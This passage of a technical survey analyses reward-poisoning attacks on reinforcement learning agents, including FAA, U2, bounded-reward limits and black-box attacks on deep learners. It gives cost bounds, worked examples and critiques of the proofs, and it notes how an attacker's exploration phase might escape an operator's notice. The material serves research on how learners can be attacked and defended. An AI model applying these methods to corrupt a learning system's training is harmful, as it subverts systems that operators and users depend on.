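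The linear growth of the adaptive attacks is better supported, but Corollary 6 doesn't cover it, because the corollary allows only on the order of log |S| target states. A plot in Zhang's thesis shows 5 target actions on the 6-state chain and 11 on the 12-state chain, one for every ordinary state. With 11 targets, the factor (|A|/ε)^k in FAA's bound is 20¹¹, or about 200 trillion. Zhang and colleagues take the linear growth as a sign that the bound could be improved.

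*Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a set of tutorial slides, gives a looser condition for FAA, that the target policy differs from the optimal policy in only k states. Under this condition the chain has k = 1 at any length, which would fit the measurements much better. But the theorem's k includes every state the attacker cares about, even those where the learner would have done what the attacker wants without an attack, and nobody has proved the looser version.

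### A grid, and a search that fails without help

In the next experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured an attack's progress by the number of target actions the learner had adopted after each step, averaged over 20 runs. They used chains of 6 and 12 states and a 10×10 grid in which each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal adds 1. On the grid they set two target policies, with 9 and 18 target states. In both, the target actions form a path, so a learner that enters at the beginning and takes the target actions it was taught moves from one target state to the next.

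FAA always begins with the target square farthest from the start, which here is the top-left corner. In the first policy, the path begins at that corner, so FAA was already fast and TD3 could add little. In the second policy, the corner is in the middle of the path. The learner follows the actions it has just learned through the second half, and the attacker has to bring it back to teach the first half. For this policy, FAA took about 1,000 steps and FAA with TD3 took about 500.

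TD3 alone never taught all the target actions in any of the four tasks. It succeeded only in target states that the learner visited often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random noise in the perturbations rarely leads the learner to target states when these are few and scattered. This is plausible for the grid, but on the chains nearly every state is a target. The substitute loss may also contribute, since it penalizes the attacker whenever it teaches the learner to navigate. TD3 also discounted future losses by a factor of 0.99 per step, which reduces a loss 1,000 steps away to about 0.00004 of its size.

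The abstract of the 2020 paper reports that an attacker can find effective attacks with deep reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the method found them only after people had supplied the main idea, which was to lead the learner to each target state.

### A deep Q-network

The same decision process can describe an attack on any learner whose behaviour and updates depend on an internal state. For a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the Q-table with a neural network, that state is the network's parameters and the stored experience it learns from. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a DQN in CartPole, a standard test in which the learner moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The learner earns 1 point per step until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or 200 steps have passed.

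The DQN had already learned to balance the pole for the full 200 steps when the attack began. The attacker wanted it to perform as badly as possible, and the attacker's loss was the current policy's expected score. To keep the attack state small, Zhang and colleagues froze every layer of the network except the last. They compared TD3's attack with a simple one that subtracts 1.1 from every reward, turning each point for staying up into a penalty of 0.1. The DQN's performance collapsed much faster under TD3's attack.

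The experiment shows that an adaptive attack can damage a neural network learner, but it is weak evidence about how fast such attacks are. The attacker had no target policy, most of the network could not change, and the adaptive attack was compared with one simple fixed attack instead of the best one a search could find.

### How fast any reward-giver can be

An experiment can show that a particular attack takes 13 steps, but not the minimum number of steps that any attack needs. The best source for such a minimum is the work on helpful teaching by Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, who also devised NavTeach.

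They define the teaching dimension as the expected number of steps the best teacher needs in the worst case over all target policies, starting Q-tables and environments of a given size. The target policy names one action in every state, and teaching ends as soon as the learner has adopted it. The teacher sees the Q-table and has no cap on its rewards. With a single reward, it can move the action just taken to the top or bottom of that state's ranking of actions, or leave the ranking unchanged. An attacker with a cap can do no better than this teacher, so lower bounds on teaching time also apply to attacks.

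The results depend on how much the teacher controls.

| Level | What the teacher controls | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State, action, reward and next state | \|S\| |
| 2 | State, reward and next state | \|S\| (\|A\| − 1) |
| 3 | Reward, and which of the possible next states occurs | order of \|S\| \|A\| H × (1/(1 − ε))^D |
| 4 | Reward only | order of \|S\| \|A\| H × (1/(p(1 − ε)))^D |

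Here H is the length of an episode, p is the smallest nonzero transition probability, and D is the number of moves to the hardest state to reach. The exponential factors at Levels 3 and 4 appear in both the upper and lower limits. The attacker in reward poisoning is at Level 4.

A Level 1 teacher puts the learner in each state once, replaces its action with the target action and rewards it heavily. With 100 states, this takes 100 steps. A Level 2 teacher has to accept whatever action the learner picks, so with four actions the limit rises to 300 steps.

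That figure comes from a lemma about a single state. Suppose n actions rank above the target action. When the learner picks one of them, the teacher sends it to the bottom, leaving n − 1. When the learner happens to explore the target action, the teacher moves it to the top and is finished. When the learner explores an action that already ranks below the target, the visit is wasted. Adding up the three cases gives an expected number of visits of

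T(n) = n / [ 1 − ε(|A| − 1 − n)/(|A| − 1) ]

If the target starts in last place, n is |A| − 1 and the term with ε vanishes. The expected number of visits is then exactly |A| − 1, because lucky picks of the target offset wasted visits. With five actions and ε = 0.1, a target that starts in fourth place takes 3.08 visits on average.

These theorems cover the versions of Q-learning that Jin and colleagues proved efficient. The results also carry over to SARSA, which makes each update one step later than Q-learning does. If a SARSA learner visits the same state twice in a row, it acts the second time before updating on the first visit, so teaching it the target action in a state can take up to 2|A| − 2 visits. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues left open whether similar limits hold for learners that adjust a policy directly, such as policy gradient methods.

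### The peacock

At Levels 3 and 4 the learner has to travel from state to state, and an example that Zhang, Bharti and colleagues call the peacock shows how slow this can be. Every episode starts at the first state of a long neck, a row of D states. The neck leads to a tail of many states side by side. In each neck state, only one action can move the learner forward. Any other action drops it into a trap, where it stays until the episode ends. Every action in the tail also leads to the trap, so the learner can visit at most one tail state per episode.

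In each tail state the target action starts in last place, and the teacher needs |A| − 1 visits. Suppose it has already taught the learner to favour the forward action all along the neck, and can make that action succeed every time. The learner still explores. It gets through the neck only if it takes its preferred action D times in a row, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^D. Each failure uses up an episode. The total is therefore at least

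(|S| − D − 1)(|A| − 1) H × (1/(1 − ε))^D

For D = 10 and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is only 2.9. At Level 4, however, the forward action may fail even when the learner takes it. If it succeeds half the time, the factor becomes

(1 / (0.5 × 0.9))^10 ≈ 2,900

Chance in the environment accounts for 1,024 of this and exploration for the remaining 2.9. With episodes of 20 steps, one visit to a chosen state at the far end takes about 59,000 steps on average, compared with 57 for a teacher who can choose among the possible outcomes. (In this work ε is the whole probability of taking an action other than the preferred one. The 2020 attack paper also lets exploration land on the preferred action, so with two actions its ε = 0.1 corresponds to 0.05 here, and the factor is about 1,700.)

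For Level 4, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues replace the tail with a branching tree, so that one neck can lead to many end states without making any transition very unlikely. Their proof counts the trips to each end state separately. But a learner that explores inside the tree may reach a different end state that also needs teaching, so the true limit is somewhat lower than the published one. This does not change the part due to chance, (1/p)^D.

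FAA's bound gets worse as ε approaches zero. In the peacock, however, exploration only makes the learner fall off the neck, so a learner that never explores (ε = 0) is the easiest to teach. Even then, a Level 4 teacher faces the factor (1/p)^D.

Finding the fastest way to teach a learner in a particular environment can also be hard. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues proved that for a Level 3 teacher the problem is at least as hard as a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through every point on a map of one-way roads. In their proof, each point becomes a state with two actions, and the learner starts out preferring the wrong action in every state. One visit corrects a state, so the fastest way to teach the learner is to take it along the shortest route through all of them. The proof does not cover a teacher who controls only rewards.

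### What "polynomial time" leaves out

Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that adaptive attacks succeed in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, "under mild conditions". The peacock does not contradict their theorem, because FAA's bound contains the ε-diameter, which can be exponential in the number of states. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, each state added to the peacock's neck makes the journey to the tail about 2.2 times as long.

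No attack can avoid this. Targeting a single state does not help if that state is in the tail, because the attacker cannot teach the learner anything there until it arrives. In a grid world the learner can undo a wrong move, but where one wrong move ends the attempt, fixed and adaptive attacks can both take exponentially long.

If every state is reasonably easy to reach, a teacher who controls only the rewards needs on the order of |S||A|H steps. Without a teacher, the efficient algorithms of Jin and colleagues need on the order of H³|S||A|/d² steps to find a policy whose total reward is within d of the best. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues add that with an optimal teacher, plain greedy Q-learning learns as fast as the better algorithms, though it may never find the best policy by itself.

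The bound for learning alone contains no term for distance, because a state that the learner almost never reaches hardly affects its total reward. Teaching takes exponentially many steps because it requires the right preference in every state, however remote. Counting off-target rounds imposes the same requirement in every target state. Rakhsha and colleagues instead count off-target actions, and a wrong preference at the end of a neck that the learner rarely gets through adds almost nothing to that count.

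## 2021: attacking unknown learners in an unknown environment

The Fast Adaptive Attack (FAA) needs the learner's Q-table, its learning rate and the environment's transition probabilities. In 2021 Rakhsha and colleagues dropped all three requirements. Their attack, U2, works on any learner that reliably finds good policies, and the attacker learns about the environment as it goes.

The attack is possible because the attacker faces many learners instead of one. L learners arrive one after another, and each trains for T steps in the same environment. The paper's examples are autopilots for vehicles and personal assistants that learn their users' preferences. The attacker can use the early learners to find out how the environment works, then apply that knowledge to the rest. It sees the learners' states, actions and true rewards, but not their algorithms or estimates. Its objective again combines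 perturbation with a penalty λ for each off-target action. The target policy names one action in every state.

U2 needs a list of the states and actions, the probability of starting in each state, the noise level of the rewards and the learners' discount factor. The paper's description of this attacker as having no knowledge of the environment is therefore a slight exaggeration.

### The attack on a known environment

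The unknown learner was easier to handle than the unknown environment. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, had already shown how to attack an unknown learner in an environment the attacker knows. Like Huang and Zhu's attacker, theirs picks fixed false rewards under which the target policy is the best one. Unlike the earlier attack, it also chooses those rewards to keep total perturbation low.

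Some learners score a policy by its long-run average reward per step. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, extended the attack to learners that discount future rewards. Their score is the discounted sum of rewards times 1 − γ, which puts it on the same scale as a single reward. In both cases, the attacker wants the target policy to outscore every other policy by a margin η.

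With 10 states and 4 actions there are over a million other policies. But the attacker only has to check the policies that differ from the target in a single state, and there are 30 of those. Take one that chooses action a in state s and follows the target policy everywhere else. Its score differs from the target policy's by

μ(s, a) × [ Q†(s, a) − V†(s) ]

The bracket is what the learner gains each time it deviates: the value of taking a once and then returning to the target policy, less the value of never deviating. The factor μ(s, a) is the share of its time that the deviating policy spends in s. To put this policy η behind the target, the attacker must turn each gain into a loss of at least η/μ(s, a). If it leaves the rewards for target actions alone, the smallest penalty that does this is

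χ(s, a) = [ Q†(s, a) − V†(s) + η/μ(s, a) ]₊

where the + again means that a negative total counts as 0. Any larger penalty also works. The last term is large for states the learner seldom visits, because a rare mistake has to be expensive to lower the score by η.

(The 2021 paper prints the same formula but leaves the factor 1 − γ out of its definition of the score. Under that definition the penalty is larger than necessary, and the attack still succeeds.)

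### A two-state example

Suppose an environment has two states. Each step from state 2 earns a reward of 1, and each step from state 1 earns nothing. In either state the learner can choose to stay or switch, but one time in ten the opposite happens. The best policy is to switch out of state 1 and stay in state 2, which earns an average of 0.9 per step. The attacker wants the learner to stay in state 1 and switch out of state 2.

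A learner that follows the target policy but deviates once is in state 2 at the next step with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, which is worth 0.8 in extra reward. After that the deviation makes no difference, because the target policy leads to state 1 with the same probability from either state. A policy that always deviates in one of the two states spends half its time there. With a margin of 0.05, the penalty for each off-target action is therefore 0.8 + 0.05/0.5 = 0.9.

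| Policy | True average reward | Average reward under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Head for state 2 (the best policy) | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Always switch | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Always stay | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Head for state 1 (the target) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the learner discounts at γ = 0.9 and starts in either state with equal probability, the gain from deviating falls to 0.72 and the penalty to 0.82.

The attacker could get the same result with smaller perturbations by adding 0.45 to the reward for every target action and subtracting 0.45 from the reward for any other action. But it would have to change the reward at every step, for a total perturbation of 450,000 over a million steps.

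### Why good learners are cheap to attack

A no-regret learner takes off-target actions less and less often, so an attacker who uses only penalties has to intervene less over time. In the example, each off-target action gains the learner 0.8 and incurs a penalty of 0.9, and the net loss of 0.1 adds to its regret. If its regret after T steps is √T, it reaches 1,000 after a million steps, which corresponds to about 10,000 off-target actions and about 9,000 in total penalties. The total penalty grows at the same √T rate as the regret.

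The general bound in the first 2020 paper has the same form. The number of off-target actions is at most a constant times the learner's regret plus a fixed amount for the start of training. A faster learner takes fewer off-target actions under the false rewards, so attacking it requires less reward poisoning.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested this on a four-state environment in which moves succeed 90% of the time and otherwise land the learner in a random state. The learner used UCRL, a no-regret algorithm that builds an optimistic model of the environment. Over 20 runs, the attacker's average cost per step fell toward zero when it left the rewards for target actions unchanged. When it could also change those rewards, the total cost grew in proportion to time. The follow-up paper repeated the test with Q-learning at a constant exploration rate of 0.001, against an attacker who altered transitions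 as well as rewards. The average cost levelled off above zero because that learner never stops taking random actions.

### Exploration by coin flips

An attacker that doesn't know the environment can't compute the penalties. It needs to see every action in every state often enough to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities, but it can't directly make the learner try anything.

In U2's exploration phase, the attacker records the true reward but gives the learner a reward of 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin flip. Every policy then earns an average of 0.5 per step. But a few tries can't rule out that an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55, so a learner that reliably finds good policies has to keep exploring. A constant reward of 0.5 would also make all actions equally good, but it would encourage less exploration, because small differences are much easier to rule out when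 rewards don't vary.

The lemma behind this describes a learner by two numbers. In any environment, after T steps, it finds a policy whose score is within d of the best, and it fails to do so with probability at most β. Let g be the smallest share of time that any policy taking the action in question spends in the state in question. With probability at least 1 − q, the learner then takes that action there at least

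(g/d)² × 0.02 ℓ² / [ log(8/q) + 1.34 ℓ ] times, where ℓ = log(q/4β)

The lemma requires q to be at least 4β and d to be below about 0.35g. (The paper's own letters for η, d and q are ε, α and δ.)

For g = 0.2, d = 0.01, q = 0.1 and β = 0.001, (g/d)² is 400 and ℓ is 3.22, so the lemma guarantees 400 × 0.207/8.70, or about 9.5 visits per learner. A learner whose regret grows like √T has an average shortfall of about 0.01 after 10,000 steps, so this is only about one visit per thousand steps. Such a learner would need about a million steps to reach d = 0.001, where the guarantee rises to about 950 visits, the same rate per step.

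### Two alternatives the learner can't rule out

The proof compares the coin-flip environment with two others that differ from it only in the action under study. In one, that action is rewarded with probability 1/2 + d/g, and in the other with probability 1/2 − d/g. With the numbers above, these are 55% and 45%. The difference is just large enough that every policy within d of the best takes the action in the first alternative and none does in the second.

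Suppose that under coin flips the learner took the action fewer than 9.5 times with a probability of 0.1. In those runs it ends training either favouring the action or not, and one of these outcomes must account for at least 0.05 of that probability. Excluding runs with unusually lopsided coin flips removes at most 0.025. In the remaining runs, the learner has so little evidence about the action that each run is at least 4β/q = 0.04 times as likely in either alternative as it is under coin flips. So in one of the alternatives, the learner's final choice is wrong with a probability of at least 0.025 × 0.04 = 0.001. This equals β, so the learner would break its guarantee if it took the action fewer than 9.5 times with a probability above 0.1.

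The minimum in the definition of g comes from the second alternative. A policy that hardly ever reaches the state loses almost nothing by taking the bad action there, so the payoff has to drop far enough to cause a significant loss even for the policy that reaches the state least often.

Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, had proved a similar result for one algorithm, UCBZero, which is Jin and colleagues' version of Q-learning with every reward set to zero. The learner therefore follows only its exploration bonuses and heads for whatever it has tried least. Over K episodes, it takes each action in each state a number of times proportional to K and to the square of the highest probability with which any policy reaches that state. Zhang, Ma and Singla left open whether zero-reward versions of other efficient algorithms would give tighter bounds.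 Rakhsha and colleagues' lemma answers only part of this question, although they say it settles it in favour of all no-regret learners. The lemma covers a very wide class of learners but contains no tighter bound, and its guarantee depends on the policy that reaches the state least often, whereas UCBZero's depends on the one that reaches it most often.

### From observations to penalties

After each learner, the attacker pools everything it has seen. For an action the learners have taken N times in some state, it computes the average true reward and how often each next state followed. It then draws a margin of error around each: u/√N for the reward, and w/√N for the transition probabilities (the sum of the errors over all next states), where

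u = σ √[ 2 log(2|S||A|L/p) ] and w = √[ 2 log(2|S||A|L/p) + 2|S| log 2 ]

Here σ is the scale of the reward noise, and p is the risk of failure that the attacker accepts. The confidence set consists of all environments within these margins. With probability at least 1 − p, it contains the true environment after every learner in the exploration phase.

The attacker can't tell which environment in the set is the true one, so it needs penalties that work in all of them:

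χ̂(s, a) = [ Q_high(s, a) − V_low(s) + η/μ_low(s, a) ]₊

This is the earlier formula with the worst values the data allow: the highest value for the off-target action, the lowest value for the target policy, and the lowest frequency of the learner's visits to the state. These extremes may come from three different environments, so the penalty is usually larger than any single environment requires. An oversized penalty still works, but it changes the rewards more than necessary. The attacker finds the extremes by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, each time choosing the most or least favourable reward and transition probabilities within the margins.

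It then subtracts χ̂ from the true reward whenever a later learner takes an off-target action. It does not change the rewards for target actions, and it keeps the penalties fixed.

### When to stop exploring

If the attacker stops exploring early, its margins are wide and it overpays for every off-target action from then on. If it stops late, it has given more learners over to coin flips. Rakhsha and colleagues let it choose an allowance m, and exploration ends when a formula guarantees that no penalty is more than m above the ideal one. The main part of the condition is

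(4u + 4γRw) / [ (1 − γ)² √N ] ≤ m

where N is now the number of visits to the least-visited action and R is an upper estimate of the range of the true rewards.

This condition is extremely hard to meet, even in the two-state environment. If γ = 0.9, σ = 1, p = 0.05, m = 0.1 and there are 10,000 learners, then u is 5.35, w is 5.60 and R is at least 1, so N has to reach about 1.7 billion. There are four actions to observe, two in each state, so the attacker would need 6.9 billion steps even if the learners divided their time evenly among the actions. At a million steps each, estimating the environment would take 6,900 of the 10,000 learners.

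Most of that effort comes from the stopping rule, whose error bound covers any environment and is far too loose for this two-state one. The attacker could instead use the confidence set to compute the smallest plausible penalty as well as the largest, and stop when they are within m of each other. The guarantee would be the same, because the ideal penalty lies between them. In this environment, the attacker would stop after about 10 million visits to each action, or about 40 learners.

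### The cost bound, term by term

The main theorem bounds U2's average cost per step. With probability at least 1 − 4p it is at most

(k₀/L) × [ R_max + σ√(2 log(2k₀T/p)) + 1 + λ ] + (χ_max + λ + m) × B/T

The first term accounts for exploration. At most k₀ learners take part, a share k₀/L of the total. At each of their steps, the attacker may have to cancel a true reward of size up to R_max, along with its noise, and replace it with a coin-flip reward of at most 1. The attacker may also incur λ, since nothing leads an exploring learner to follow the target policy.

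The second term covers the remaining learners. B is the maximum number of off-target actions a learner takes in T steps. Each of these actions adds at most χ_max + m + λ to the attack cost, where χ_max is the largest ideal penalty and m is the allowance. The bound for the white-box attacker is the same but without m. In the two-state environment with λ = 1 and m = 0.1, the cost per off-target action is at most 1.92 for U2 and 1.82 for the white-box attacker, a difference of 5%.

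The 4p accounts for four possible failures: the confidence set may miss the true environment, exploration may need more than k₀ learners, the noise may be unusually large, or some learner may take more than B off-target actions.

Rakhsha and colleagues say U2 performs close to the white-box attack, which is true for a large enough population. k₀ grows only like log L, so the exploring share shrinks as the population grows. B grows more slowly than T, so the second term shrinks with longer training. But the population may need to be very large. If ten billion learners train in the two-state environment and each finds a policy within 0.001 of the best with probability 0.999, the theorem's formula gives a k₀ of about 220 million. That is only about 2% of the population, but the bound would be useless with fewer than 220 million learners.

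### What U2 adapts to

U2 adapts to the environment but not to the learner. The coin flips don't depend on what the learner does, and the second-phase penalties depend only on the learner's state and action, so each learner in that phase faces a non-adaptive attack. The attacker uses its observations only to decide when to end exploration and to set the penalties. Liu and Shroff's bandit attack is adaptive in much the same sense, though it keeps refining its estimates throughout.

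U2 therefore can't speed up a learner's move to the target policy. Unlike FAA, it changes the rewards and then waits for the learner to respond. How long a learner stays off target depends entirely on how quickly it learns, so the theorem needs B as an input. But U2 is more general, since the same penalties work on a learner that keeps a Q-table and on one that builds a model.

Rakhsha and colleagues suggest that a better attack would move more gradually between exploring and attacking. They compare the problem to a bandit in which each learner is one pull and each possible false reward function is an arm. This attacker would still adapt only between learners.

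### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes that the learner has some chance of visiting every state, whatever policy it follows. The chain does not meet this condition, because a learner that always moves right never visits states 1, 2 and 3. This makes g zero, so the exploration lemma does not guarantee any visits. The penalty formula also fails, because no penalty at the wall can lower the score of a policy that never gets there. If episodes started in a random state, the learner would spend at least 2.5% of its discounted time in each state at γ = 0.9, and the theorem would apply.

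It would then also require accurate learners. The error d has to be below about 0.35 times the smallest share of time any state can get, which is 0.0088 for the chain with random starts. The failure probability β has to be below 1/(8|S||A|), or 1 in 64. The attacker can't check either number in advance, but it doesn't need them to decide whether to attack, because the stopping rule uses only what it has observed. Poor explorers therefore make the first phase longer but don't lead to wrong penalties. In the second phase, the attacker does depend on the learners' competence.

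The theorem doesn't limit the size of a false reward. In the two-state environment, the attacker has to change a reward of 0 to −0.9. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) later proved in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of attack cannot achieve some target policies when false rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

Exploration would also be hard to hide. The learners in the first phase receive only noise and end up with useless policies, so an operator might well investigate after the first few. An attacker who already has records of other learners in the same environment can skip this phase, and the paper gives a separate cost bound for that case. But ordinary learners soon stop taking actions that work badly, so their records may contain little about the actions the attacker wants to promote or penalise.

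The paper reports no experiments, and its appendices contain only proofs, so it doesn't show how U2 performs in practice. The simulations in the two 2020 papers don't show this either, because they all gave the attacker full knowledge of the environment.

U2 also needs a population of learners. The attacker changes even a single exploring learner's rewards at nearly every step, so the total reward change during exploration grows in proportion to T and, as Rangi and colleagues point out, the attack cannot work on only one learner.

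## 2020 to 2025: attacks on a single unknown learner

U2 can spread its exploration over thousands of learners because it encounters them one after another. An attacker with only one learner has to start falsifying rewards before it knows where any action leads. Rangi and colleagues showed that it can still succeed with little manipulation if its penalties can be arbitrarily large.

### Penalties for the worst case

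The learner trains for T episodes of H steps and adds up its rewards without discounting. The attacker doesn't know the environment or the learner's algorithm, but assumes that the learner's regret grows like √T. It also knows H, T, the scale σ of the reward noise, and a number M such that every action's mean reward lies between −M and M. At step h of each episode, the attacker does the following:

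1. It observes the state, the action, the true reward and the next state.
2. It updates its average of the true rewards for that action in that state, along with a lower and an upper confidence limit, which start at −M and M.
3. If the learner took the target action, the attacker passes on the true reward.
4. Otherwise it replaces the reward with

low(s, π†(s)) − η + (H − h) × (lowest limit − highest limit)

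The first term is the lowest reward the target action is likely to give, and η is a safety margin. The last term covers the worst case for the rest of the episode, in which the target policy earns the lowest mean reward at every remaining step, while the off-target action leads to the highest. Even then, the penalty makes the off-target action worse by at least η, so the attacker does not need to know the transition probabilities.

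The attacker needs larger penalties because it does not know the transition probabilities. Suppose that in the earlier two-state environment, where each step from state 2 earns 1 and each step from state 1 earns nothing, episodes last 10 steps and η is 0.1. Once its estimates have settled, the attacker punishes a switch out of state 1 at the first step with a reward of 0 − 0.1 + 9 × (0 − 1) = −9.1. An attacker who knew the transition probabilities would know that the switch gains the learner only 0.8, and could use −0.9. At the last step, both attackers would use −0.1.

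The number of off-target actions is at most the learner's regret divided by η, so total perturbation grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The learner's regret also limits the number of off-target actions in the earlier attacks that use only penalties.

The proof has a gap because the false rewards drift as the attacker's estimates improve, but the learner's regret guarantee covers only environments that stay the same. A learner that behaved erratically whenever its rewards drifted could satisfy the guarantee and still defeat the attack.

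An attacker who knows M can close this gap by not estimating anything. It subtracts the fixed amount 2MH + η from the reward for every off-target action. Two policies can differ by at most 2MH in true reward over an episode, so no deviation is worth the penalty. The total perturbation is then at most (2MH + η)/η times the regret. (Regret guarantees usually assume rewards in a fixed range, and penalties this large raise them by a factor of about H, but the growth with T stays the same.)

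Estimating the rewards can make the penalties smaller, but the √T rate doesn't depend on it. The reduction may be small, because the lowest and highest limits are taken over every action in every state. If there is even one action that the learner never tries, these limits stay at least as far apart as −M and M.

### Against one learner and against many

Rangi and colleagues compare the costs of their attack and U2 in a table. They derived U2's rate of T log L + L√T for L learners from its theorem themselves. Repeating their own attack on each learner would have a total cost of L√T. The totals below set T to one million and omit constants and further logarithmic factors.

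| Learners | U2 | Single-learner attack, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 million | 0.1 million |
| 10,000 | 19.2 million | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,014 million | 1,000 million |

The saving is large for a small population and almost disappears for a large one. With a large population, U2 could do better once the missing constants are included, because it learns the transition probabilities and can use penalties closer to 0.9 than to 9.1. The two theorems also cover different learners. U2's learners discount future rewards and never start a new episode.

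### When rewards must stay between 0 and 1

Clicks and star ratings have a limited range, so an attacker can't replace one with a false reward of −9.1. Rangi and colleagues proved that if false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, there are environments and target policies for which their kind of attack fails, even if the attacker knows everything about the environment. Their example has two states, two-step episodes, and moves that always succeed.

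| State | Reward for staying | Reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1 |

The attacker wants the learner to stay in whichever state it is in. A learner that starts in state 1 and stays there for both steps earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it switches to state 2 and then stays there, the attacker can cut the reward for switching to 0, but the learner still earns 0.6 at the second step. Switching therefore earns 0.1 more than staying, and the attacker would need to set the reward for switching below −0.1 to make staying better. The gap grows with longer episodes. Over ten steps, staying in state 1 earns 2.5 and switching at once earns at least 5.4, so the reward for switching would have to be below −2.9.

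The theorem assumes that the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged. Without this restriction, the attacker could raise the first reward for staying in state 1 by slightly more than 0.1, or lower the second reward for staying in state 2 by the same amount. But it would have to keep changing the reward for as long as the learner followed the target policy. If episodes start in either state with equal probability, the smallest such change averages about 0.05 per episode, or 50,000 over a million episodes.

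The restriction is stricter than necessary when the target policy never visits some states. If every episode started in state 1, the attacker could cut the reward for staying in state 2 from 0.6 to 0.4. Leaving state 1 would then earn at most 0.4, less than the 0.5 for staying there, and the attacker would change rewards only after the learner left state 1. An attack that rarely changes rewards is therefore impossible here only because episodes may also start in state 2. The 2026 test for attackable environments requires unchanged rewards only in states that the target policy visits.

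An attacker who can also change actions avoids the obstacle. Whenever the learner chooses an action other than the target, the attacker secretly carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The learner's deviation therefore has no effect on the next state.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a two-stage black-box attack for environments where bounded rewards are enough. The attacker knows numerical features for each action in each state, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. In the first stage, the attacker picks Q-values that rank the target actions highest, estimates from the learner's moves what each action leads to, and supplies rewards that produce those Q-values. This stage has to be short because it requires false rewards for target actions too. In the second stage, the attacker uses what it observed of the target policy to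 set fixed penalties for other actions. It also temporarily corrects the rewards for target actions to offset the effects of the first stage.

If the first stage lasts T₁ of the T episodes, the main part of the attack cost grows as √(T T₁) + T/√T₁. A longer first stage adds to the cost directly but gives better estimates for the second. Setting T₁ to about √T balances these effects, for a total of order T^(3/4). For a million episodes this is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes that both stages succeed and that the learner plans optimistically with a model of the environment. If either stage fails, the attacker learns only that this method doesn't work.

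### One penalty for deep learners

These theorems don't cover the neural networks that most applications use. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) therefore replaces the theoretical guarantee with an assumption that a good learner will mostly take near-optimal actions in whatever fixed environment it faces. The attacker picks a false reward function before training and uses it throughout. It has no target policy and aims only to make the learner perform badly.

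The attack in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Xu and Singh, adds one. The learner receives

r − Δ × (distance between its action and the target action)

where the distance runs from 0 to 1. With discrete actions, it is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. With continuous ones, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it is the straight-line distance as a share of the largest possible one. If Δ is 50, an action a quarter of the way across the range costs the learner 12.5. The attacker needs only the target policy and enough computing power to evaluate it. It stores no history and estimates nothing.

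Xu and Singh prove that their false rewards give the target policy the largest possible lead over every other policy when false rewards may differ from the true ones by at most Δ times this distance. They do not prove that the lead is positive. Their bound on the attack's cost assumes that the target policy is optimal under the false rewards and that the learner finds it.

For discrete actions, this is the same kind of fixed penalty as the 2MH + η above, so a large enough Δ guarantees success against a no-regret learner. In MountainCar, a test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, each step gives a reward of −1 and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, so a penalty just over 200 would outweigh any possible gain. In the experiments, penalties of 3 to 5 were enough, which suggests that the worst-case guarantee requires a far larger penalty than a typical attack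 needs.

The experiments used random, mediocre and expert target policies. The following results are averages over ten runs, and the distances are averages over all of training.

| Environment and target | Δ | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Perturbation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| CartPole, expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, expert | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
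| Walker2d, mediocre | 30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 |

The attack clearly succeeded on Acrobot. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the learner's actions stayed a third of the maximum distance from the target. In CartPole, the attacker changed the reward by an average of 1.20 per step, which is more than the true reward of 1. Raising Δ doesn't always raise the total change to the reward, because the learner deviates less often when each deviation is penalized more heavily.

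Xu and Singh also tested attackers that had to stop once their total perturbation reached a limit. The learner usually kept to the target policy for a long time after the attack stopped, because it had learned to avoid other actions and seldom retried them. A rival attack that also raised the rewards for target actions reached the limit much sooner, and every true reward after that was inconsistent with what the learner had learned from the attack.

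The published version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025), adds a proved lower bound on the attack's efficiency in general environments.

### Predicting the learner's next update

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) presents an attack that takes the learner's progress into account, which a fixed penalty does not. It targets policy-gradient learners, which use a neural network to assign a probability to each action. The learner collects a batch of experience, then adjusts the network to make actions that preceded high rewards more likely.

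The attacker can alter only C of the K batches, each by a limited amount, before the learner uses them. It can target rewards, states or actions. When it targets rewards, it handles each batch as follows.

1. It takes a copy of the learner and works out what policy the true rewards would produce.
2. It searches for false rewards, within the limit, that would bring the next policy as close as possible to the target policy.
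3. It measures how much the two resulting policies differ.
4. It sends the false rewards if this difference ranks high enough among those it has seen so far. With 20 poisonings left and 100 batches to come, the difference has to be in the top 20%.

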